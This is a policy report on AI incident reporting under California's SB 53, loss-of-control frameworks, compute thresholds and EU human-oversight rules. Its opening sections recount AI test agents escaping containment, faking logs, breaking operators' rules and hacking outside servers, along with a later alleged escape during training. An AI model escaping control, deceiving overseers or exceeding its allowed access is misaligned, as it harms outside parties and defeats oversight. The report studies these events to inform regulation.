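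Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena think a hack that caused little financial damage and no injuries is too remote from mass casualties. The clause in SB 53 requires a material increase in the chance of an enormous loss, and access to five datasets is weak evidence of that. One could still argue that SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control as routes to catastrophe, and that the agents did both at once. Snow's conclusion was defensible, though no court has tested it.

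The clause also does not require a company to report to the state until it has decided whether its agents used deception and how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe, which may take a long investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that this order is wrong because reporting is supposed to produce this information. They add that New York and Illinois have the same problem because they define critical safety incidents in identical terms.

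The state would have learned little from a report anyway. A report must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Hugging Face could also have filed one, since the public can use the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. However, the office must review reports from developers and may choose whether to review those from anyone else.

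Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the threshold is so high, an absence of reports could mean that companies are breaking the law or that they have nothing that it requires them to report.

The incident fits the EU wording, because OpenAI had failed to direct its models reliably. Stix and colleagues say this wording arguably covers even a model that cheats on a test, or a coding agent that deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing. The incident also fits the senators' definition, since the agents broke their operators' rules and went beyond the scope of the test. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* required "no clear path to regaining control". The incident does not meet that standard,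 because Hugging Face ended the intrusion within days.

### Three attempts at precision

Stix and colleagues proposed to grade loss of control instead of choosing one definition. They reviewed 130 works and compared the scenarios in them by severity (how many people a scenario affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). They then distinguished three degrees:

- deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain
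- bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain
- strict loss of control, which is as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction

To place scenarios on the scale, they estimated the cost of each in dollars and converted it into a score from 0 to 100, with $550 trillion at the top:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Deviation covers incidents costing up to about $1.4 billion, or a score of 62. The team got this limit by adjusting for inflation the $1 billion threshold at which a 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. If the Hugging Face incident had cost a hypothetical $10 million, it would score about 47 and count as a deviation. It would have to cost about 140 times as much to reach the next degree.

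The scale is weakest at the lower end. Of the 40 loss-of-control scenarios in the literature, only 12 contained enough detail for a cost estimate, and the lowest estimate was $30 billion. None of the 12 is a deviation, the degree that covers the Hugging Face incident, so the scale defines that degree without any scenarios in it. The scale also uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, because the literature contained so little information about how long events would last. An agent that is cheap to stop once but escapes again every month would therefore receive a low score each time.

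*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) begins by defining control itself as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a farmer who has a good harvest but cannot cook lacks control over dinner. Control has four requirements. People must be able to set and change their goals. They need a working loop in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They need "requisite variety", or enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The goals of each part of the system must also fit the goals of the whole.

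Applied to July, this gives a more detailed diagnosis than any of the legal texts. OpenAI's goal was to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment. The agents' pursuit of the answers did not fit that goal, and the barriers could not handle a flaw OpenAI did not know about. Sensing also failed. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers and regained it on its own.

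Chin and colleagues stress that control is a matter of degree and depends on whose control is meant and at what level. For example, OpenAI could lose control of a test without losing control of the company. They also argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI system gains any. This broad definition is useful for finding out what went wrong, but it makes a poor legal trigger because any firm that reliably misses a target has lost control of something. They accept that, on their definition, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time.

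Barrett and colleagues offer something closer to a test an engineer could apply. They use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method safety engineers have used for years in industries where accidents kill people. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then maps who or what controls each part of the system. The analyst then identifies which control actions would be unsafe and how they could come about. Control is lost when the system goes outside its safety constraints, the limits it must stay within.

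One constraint in OpenAI's test was that the agents should have no route to the internet. The agents broke it as soon as they reached the internet, before they accessed Hugging Face. An analyst using STPA would not need to decide whether the agents meant to deceive anyone, because the method allows for hazards that arise when every component works as designed. The faked logs would count as a failure of the sensors that the human controllers relied on.

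Barrett and colleagues developed their framework for a simple system with one controller and leave systems of many interacting agents to future work, but there were hundreds of agents at Hugging Face. They also wrote it for people who run AI systems, so a regulator who borrowed the idea would have to ask who sets the constraints. If companies set their own, a company that promised little would seldom violate them.

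### Wider reporting and a shorter deadline

The November recommendations would require developers to report more kinds of incidents and, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The announcement in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It warns that without stricter checks, people could lose sight of AI development and lose control of it.

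The wider definition would make more difference than the shorter deadline, because SB 53 as it stands did not require a report on the Hugging Face incident. If it had, and if OpenAI had discovered its agents' role on the day of its announcement, the report would have been due on 5 August under the present deadline and on 23 July under the proposed one.

A 48-hour limit would also make the moment of discovery worth disputing, because SB 53 starts the clock when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, but whether that counts as discovering the attack in July is a legal question.

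Arnold and Llerena want rapid reports only for the few incidents that need an immediate response from the police or others, and they think reports on events like the Hugging Face hack could wait longer. If a full report would distract engineers from fixing the problem, a company could send a brief notice first and the details later. SB 53 allows developers to amend a report but does not require them to complete an unfinished one.

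The lawyers care more about what a report contains. Their list of missing facts begins with questions from Stephen Casper, the computer scientist who helped lead the Singapore agenda. He asks how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how their safeguards differed from those of public models, and how much effort it took to stop them. The lawyers add other questions, such as how long the company took to detect the breach and warn those affected. Casper's questions help to establish how likely the behaviour is to recur, while the lawyers' questions help to establish whether the company was careful.

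### Where to draw the line

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends that legal instruments distinguish between deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control, and attach different duties to each. It warns that governments will otherwise overreact to minor failures and prepare too little for serious ones. A graded scale can also include near misses, which show where a system is weak before it does great damage.

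However, a grade is hard to assign in the first 48 hours because it depends on costs that nobody yet knows. The company would also be grading itself and would have a reason to choose the lowest degree. A law that required reports only for the bounded degree and above would repeat SB 53's gap, since Apollo's $1.4 billion threshold is close to the statute's $1 billion.

Arnold and Llerena also want to catch near misses but distrust the vocabulary. They would let loss of control or deception trigger a report without requiring either. Developers would also report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that exposed failures of safety or security. "Unexpected" is hardly more precise than "deceptive", and a court might struggle to apply it. To address this, they would give an agency limited power to refine the categories as it learns,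 which the Legislature has been reluctant to do.

OpenAI has proposed a narrower standard. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company, which had opposed SB 53, now wanted a stronger law. Under the wording quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would have to monitor models in training or evaluation for behaviour that could get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential information. A lawyer can apply that standard without a theory of control, and the July incident meets it. But the wording requires monitoring and does not mention reporting.

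It would also miss some escapes. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent left its test environment during training and used an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, the company detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No confidential information seems to have been at risk. An engineer would still consider the event worth recording, because the same barrier had failed again and nothing stopped the run automatically.

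That allegation comes from the lawsuit the state filed on 16 November, which relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law. The state says OpenAI admitted that it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", although it had made only 27 such incidents public. The allegations are unproven, and the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found.

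If the figure is right, a rule requiring a full report for every escape would have produced more than 80 reports from one company, while SB 53 required none for the worst of the escapes. A workable compromise is to require prompt notice when an agent crosses a state-defined boundary and affects an outsider, and a periodic count of all other escapes. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for many events, and would let companies combine and anonymise them so that companies that look for problems are not worse off than those that do not.

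Someone would still have to read the incident reports. In the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, Scott Singer and colleagues write that how California sorts incident information is one of the choices that will shape its management of these risks for years. Michael Chen, a co-author, has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

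## Training-compute thresholds

SB 53's reporting duties apply only to developers of frontier models, so a company has to know whether it has trained one to tell whether it must report an escape. California and the EU both use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. California's is ten times as high, at 10²⁶.

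### Counting the operations

A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to predict what comes next. This takes about two operations for each parameter, or weight. The computer then works backward to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. This gives a common approximation:

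training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore uses about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is just above the EU's threshold and about an eighth of California's. A model of the same size would need more than 83 trillion training tokens to be covered by California's SB 53.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, about 5,300 chips would train the example model in 12 weeks, though real chips rarely run at full speed for long.

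Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) allow either method and tolerate an error of 30%, which matters for models near the threshold. If a developer estimates its model's training compute at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and so outside the rules, the true figure could be 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

The guidelines also specify which computation counts. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training text and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude safety tests and abandoned experiments. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but has no comparable list of exclusions.

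### The case for compute as a first filter

Researchers have found in experiments that language models' errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as training compute grows. These regularities, called scaling laws, are the scientific basis for the thresholds. Heim and Koessler reason that more compute correlates with lower error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

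They still consider training compute the best measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model or its data. A company could train a model to score badly on a particular test of dangerous skills, but it cannot easily cut compute without making the model worse. Compute also tracks cost. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the computation costs about $7 million for a 10²⁵ run and $70 million for a 10²⁶ run, so a threshold at either level would not affect most university laboratories. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) takes a similar view, calling such thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

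Because training compute is a crude measure, Heim and Koessler want it to trigger only fairly light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results would determine which safeguards the developer needs. Heim and Koessler compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full ecological assessment only where a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

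Policymakers took the idea of measuring training compute from research, but research did not supply the specific thresholds. The policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that no machine-learning research had shown models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. President Biden used that threshold in a 2023 executive order, and most supporters of SB 1047 defended it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

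Lawmakers in the EU and California also rejected Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training, the large initial run. Both count later stages as well. Heim and Koessler had argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, that later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that it was impractical to recount every time a customer adapted a model.

### Reasoning models, distillation and falling costs

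The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds were likely to fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her and lists three developments that support her argument: models that use more computation when answering, small models that learn from large ones, and fine-tuning that takes little compute.

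Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047. He said the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. Signing one bill after vetoing the other is easier to defend if one accepts Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude measure should trigger light duties, since SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. By the same principle, the November 2026 proposals for compulsory testing and shutdown powers would need a better measure of danger.

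The thresholds faced their first large test in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, weeks after Heim and Koessler had last revised their paper. The model learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Its results improve when it has more time to think, but neither threshold includes that computation because it happens after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

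By mid-2025, according to industry observers, the later stages of training accounted for 10–20% of training compute. This undermines the claim that those stages were too small to matter and makes the decision to count them look sensible. But counting their compute captures little of their effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that the techniques used in these stages can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

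Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, creates a wider gap. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example writes 1 trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so this takes about 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 4 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer then trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including that text, which takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total under the EU guidelines is 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of the threshold, because the European Commission lets developers leave out the computation that trained the larger "parent" model.

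Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. California has no equivalent provision. Lawmakers removed models below the bill's compute threshold from SB 53 before passing it, according to the California Assembly's analysis. They acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

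Falling costs cause the opposite problem. The computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has been doubling about every 2.1 years. If that continues, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost about $13 million in 2029, and the threshold will cover many models that are no longer near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Crowell's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes another forecast of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

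Raising the threshold would reduce this excess but miss more small, capable models, and lowering it would do the reverse. Heim and Koessler recognised in 2024 that it was not obvious which to do. Evidence since then supports Hooker's view that the link is weak, but the filter is still of some use. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticise thresholds, expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold lawmakers set today. The main failure is therefore that thresholds miss smaller models that are nearly as capable.

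### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate AI at the level of the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that AI development is more like banking than like making drugs. American law already regulates banks and insurers largely as institutions, because their products change quickly and one failure of process can make a safe product risky overnight, while regulators approve drugs one by one because drugs change slowly.

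They also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together, none of which crosses a threshold. Training compute does not measure how many copies of a model a company runs, which mattered in the Hugging Face attack a year later.

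Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger depends on the "express or foreseeable aim" of matching or surpassing typical human cognition, which lawyers could dispute as easily as the definition of training compute. It also would not cover an efficient laboratory that built a dangerous model for $300 million. They accept that lawmakers might choose a different spending threshold, or count only spending on compute.

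SB 53 combines the two approaches. A company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or starts to, is a frontier developer and must publish basic information and report incidents. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework too. A committee added the revenue test in July 2025, the month Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper came out, but the California Assembly's stated reason was to spare smaller startups. The threshold was initially $100 million, and lawmakers raised it to $500 million by September.

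Tests based on revenue and research spending cover different companies. A new laboratory that raises $3 billion and spends half of it on training before it sells anything would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's test in its first year, but it would not be "large" under SB 53. An established company might be "large" but not meet their test. Lawfare gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen, an open Chinese model, extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service and the law counted the original developer's computation too, Airbnb might technically qualify as a frontier developer. If the law did not count it, companies could build near-frontier products on open models and avoid the rules.

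The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a clearer answer. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 200-billion-parameter example, the threshold would be 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than adapting the model for customer service would need.

| Rule | Test for the model | Test for the company | Who can change the figures |
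|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None | The Commission |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | None | A state agency |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | The Legislature |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | None | More than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development | Left open |

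### What scientists and lawyers want from a threshold

Hooker and her critics disagree about how well compute predicts danger, but they agree that this is the main test of a threshold. Lawyers also ask whether a company can be certain in advance that a rule applies, whether outsiders can check at little expense, and how easily officials can change the number.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The statutory text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws. It requires the department to consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether other people can verify the result. Heim and Koessler gave the same three advantages for compute, although this does not show that legislators took them from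 the paper. The list does not include how well the compute threshold identifies dangerous models. The department must keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which need not be the most dangerous ones.

A threshold can provide legal certainty and still go out of date. In *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025), LawAI, the institute where Arnold and Llerena work, told the first California panel that thresholds help to keep rules narrow, but that numerical ones are particularly likely to become obsolete. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would replace thresholds with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which it wants Congress to have the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and keep current.

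A legal threshold based on a model's capabilities would come closer to what scientists want to measure. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous capability brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to look for one. Capabilities are also hardest to judge during training, when some of the risks first appear. Heim and Koessler avoid both problems by using capability tests only after compute has brought a model under the law.

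Giving an agency power to update a definition is also harder in the United States than in the EU. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the Supreme Court no longer defers to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and now expects Congress to authorise decisions of major economic or political importance in clear words. A federal agency would therefore need explicit authority to rewrite a compute threshold.

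### Who has changed the numbers

As of the latest available records, neither threshold had changed. The European Commission can change the EU threshold by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The AI Act requires the Commission to do so when changes in algorithms or hardware make it necessary.

Pressure to use this power has grown since 2025. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption of risk. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but put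 off the criteria for designating models individually, which the EU would need to deal with distilled models.

Bertuzzi (2026) noted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a position on the threshold, although it expected enforcement to begin in August and tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months. The EU amended the AI Act in July but did not change the threshold. In November the Act's scientific panel discussed its first areas of work. The topics in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* include evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, but not the threshold.

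California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions. It took public comments on them until 1 June 2026, and its first report to the Legislature is due by 1 January 2027. The state's register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed as of August. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition by regulation every year from 2027, according to LegiPlex's summary.

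## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI depend on what people use a system for, rather than on how its developer trained it. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants, grading students and checking travellers at a border. For these uses, Article 14 requires human oversight, meaning arrangements that let a person monitor, override or stop the system.

### What Article 14 requires

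Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do the overseeing must be able to:

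- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate, although they are among the most likely users of these systems.

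The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between an AI system's provider and its deployer. If a bank buys software that scores loan applicants, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, identify measures for the bank to carry out, or do both. Under Article 26(2), the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article puts a duty on the loan officer who does the overseeing.

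These requirements do not apply yet. The rules for most high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, delayed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, so both providers and deployers have more time. Lawmakers did not change the wording of Article 14.

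### The evidence before the Act

The Commission proposed Article 14 in 2021 as part of the draft AI Act. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviewed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world, including that draft. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven, including the draft AI Act, called for "meaningful" human involvement.

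Green, then at the University of Michigan, found little evidence that any of the three approaches worked. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output. Giving officials discretion often makes decisions worse. Police in London believed a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode risk scores that favoured releasing a defendant, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

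The usual remedies for poor oversight also fell short. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias without removing it. Green thinks the difficulty is inherent in the job, since agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Oversight did sometimes help, as when child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

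The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, then ran a large experiment on the question, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play job and loan applicants, who added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a borrowed sum to return. They used the results to train models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, while the "fair" models did not.

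In the summer of 2023 the team asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair model's grades and 477 saw the generic model's. Each participant's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The team told those who saw the generic model's grades that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

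The professionals picked the applicant the model favoured only about 55% of the time, even when it graded that applicant clearly higher, and they followed the fair and generic models equally often. The generic model still affected the outcome. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women, but those who saw the generic model's grades favoured men and were less likely to choose Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans.

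Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

The experiment used small sums of money and invented tasks, so its percentages may not carry over to a real bank. But unlike many earlier experiments, it tested working professionals, and it examined whether human oversight protects fundamental rights, which is the aim of Article 14. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), accepts that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

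### Too much trust and too little

Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that their participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Article 14 mentions only automation bias. Newer work shows that both errors occur, and that how often they occur depends on the task and the people.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The AI Act does not cover military systems, but the task resembles many civilian ones in which a person checks a machine's classification.

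In the easier trials where the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Both groups refused correct advice far more often, in about 45% of these trials. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates of following its bad advice were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

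Training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment cannot establish this, because cadets differ from other students in many ways and the public took the test three years earlier. The design probably also reduced automation bias in both groups. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, a technique researchers recommend for preventing over-reliance, whereas in many workplaces the machine's answer appears first.

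The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, earlier research suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on the task.

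Some findings of automation bias may come from the choice of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine also used such experts, and their evidence of bias was much weaker.

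This partly answers Green. Experts who care about a familiar task do better than his review might suggest, but a law cannot assume that every overseer is such an expert. The judges and police officers in his review were also experts, working on real cases.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Article 14 requires human oversight to be effective but does not define "effective". Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a team from computer science, law, psychology and philosophy, tried to define it in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They started from the purpose of oversight, which they took to be reducing risk, and they consider an overseer effective only if four conditions are all met.

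| Condition | What the overseer needs | What can undermine it | Closest match in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | A real ability to change what the system does or what follows from it | A faulty stop button, or only a split second to react | The power to override and stop; "authority" in Article 26(2) |
| Access to information | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | Automation bias, or seeing the machine's answer first | The duties on understanding and interpretation; training |
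| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | Exhaustion, or a job so dull that attention wanders | Partly the power to override and stop, and awareness of automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce risk while weighing other people's interests | Prejudice, or a second role with conflicting goals | No direct match |

The first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so the team summarise their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". All four conditions are matters of degree. An assembly robot may need a stop button that works within milliseconds, while a university that uses AI to assess applications may need only staff who can disregard the AI's recommendations.

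The conditions help to explain the Joint Research Centre's results. The professionals had the power to choose either applicant. They also had some information, since they saw how each characteristic affected the grade and knew that the generic model might discriminate. Their intentions were the problem, because they put the employer's interests first. Sterz and colleagues find no direct equivalent in the Act for the condition on intentions, although they note that the Act's large fines give companies a reason to comply. A recruiter who must both hire the best candidates and prevent unfairness has the same conflict, which better software will not remove.

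Sterz and colleagues call the five abilities in Article 14 a loose collection. The stop button is very concrete, while "understand the capacities and limitations" could mean almost anything. The list names automation bias but omits tiredness, motivation and other biases, and it covers the system's output but not its input. They credit lawmakers with one improvement. The final law requires that overseers have competence and authority, which the Commission's draft mentioned only in a non-binding recital.

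The AI Act places the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias on providers, who seldom control the conditions in which overseers work. The published version of *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. When a bank uses AI to help decide loan applications, for example, the software company can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how many applications each loan officer must process in an hour. It would also be hard to prove in court that an officer had been unaware of the bias, or that awareness would have changed the decision.

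Laux earlier proposed "institutionalised distrust" as a way to stop depending on individual overseers. The proposal draws on democratic constitutions, which give people good reason to trust the government by limiting and checking officials instead of assuming that they are able and honest. AI overseers would likewise have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and decide in groups. They would have limited powers and work in the open, and courts could review their work. Laux also separates the person who takes part in a decision, such as a loan officer, from the auditor who reviews decisions afterwards, since each can lack competence or have the wrong incentives. The rule that two people must confirm a biometric match applies the same idea on a small scale, although the exemption for police and border authorities weakens it.

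### From research to standards

EU law leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the Act. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, including procedures for human oversight. When Sterz and colleagues wrote a year later, that work had produced only a few general guidelines. They warned that the standards might not survive in court, because a judge could find a company's oversight ineffective even though it had followed them.

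Laux and Ruschemeier proposed that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of knowledge on automation bias and on how people work with AI. The standards were still not in place in 2026. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules so that the necessary standards and support measures would be ready first. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued its own guidance on implementing Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

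Psychologists' work on automation bias clearly reached the Act, which uses their term. The Joint Research Centre's findings came too late to shape Article 14, because participants in its study made their choices two years after the Commission drafted the article. The team presented the results to eight policymakers from across the Commission, who discussed new guidelines, training and monitoring, but this does not show that anyone wrote the findings into a standard.

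The choice of standard determines what an auditor looks for. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two methods. An auditor can turn Article 14 into a checklist and ask, for example, whether the system has a stop button and a manual, or can test whether overseers actually catch errors. A checklist is cheaper and more predictable, but the loan software in the bank example could pass one even if no loan officer ever noticed a mistake.

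### A human, proof or a ban

The AI Act forbids a few uses and requires a human overseer for the high-risk ones. Green proposes much stricter rules for governments. Before an agency adopted an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to explain in writing why the algorithm was suitable, and show by experiment that staff could oversee it and made better decisions with it. Without that evidence, the agency could not use the algorithm to support its staff's decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. He cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

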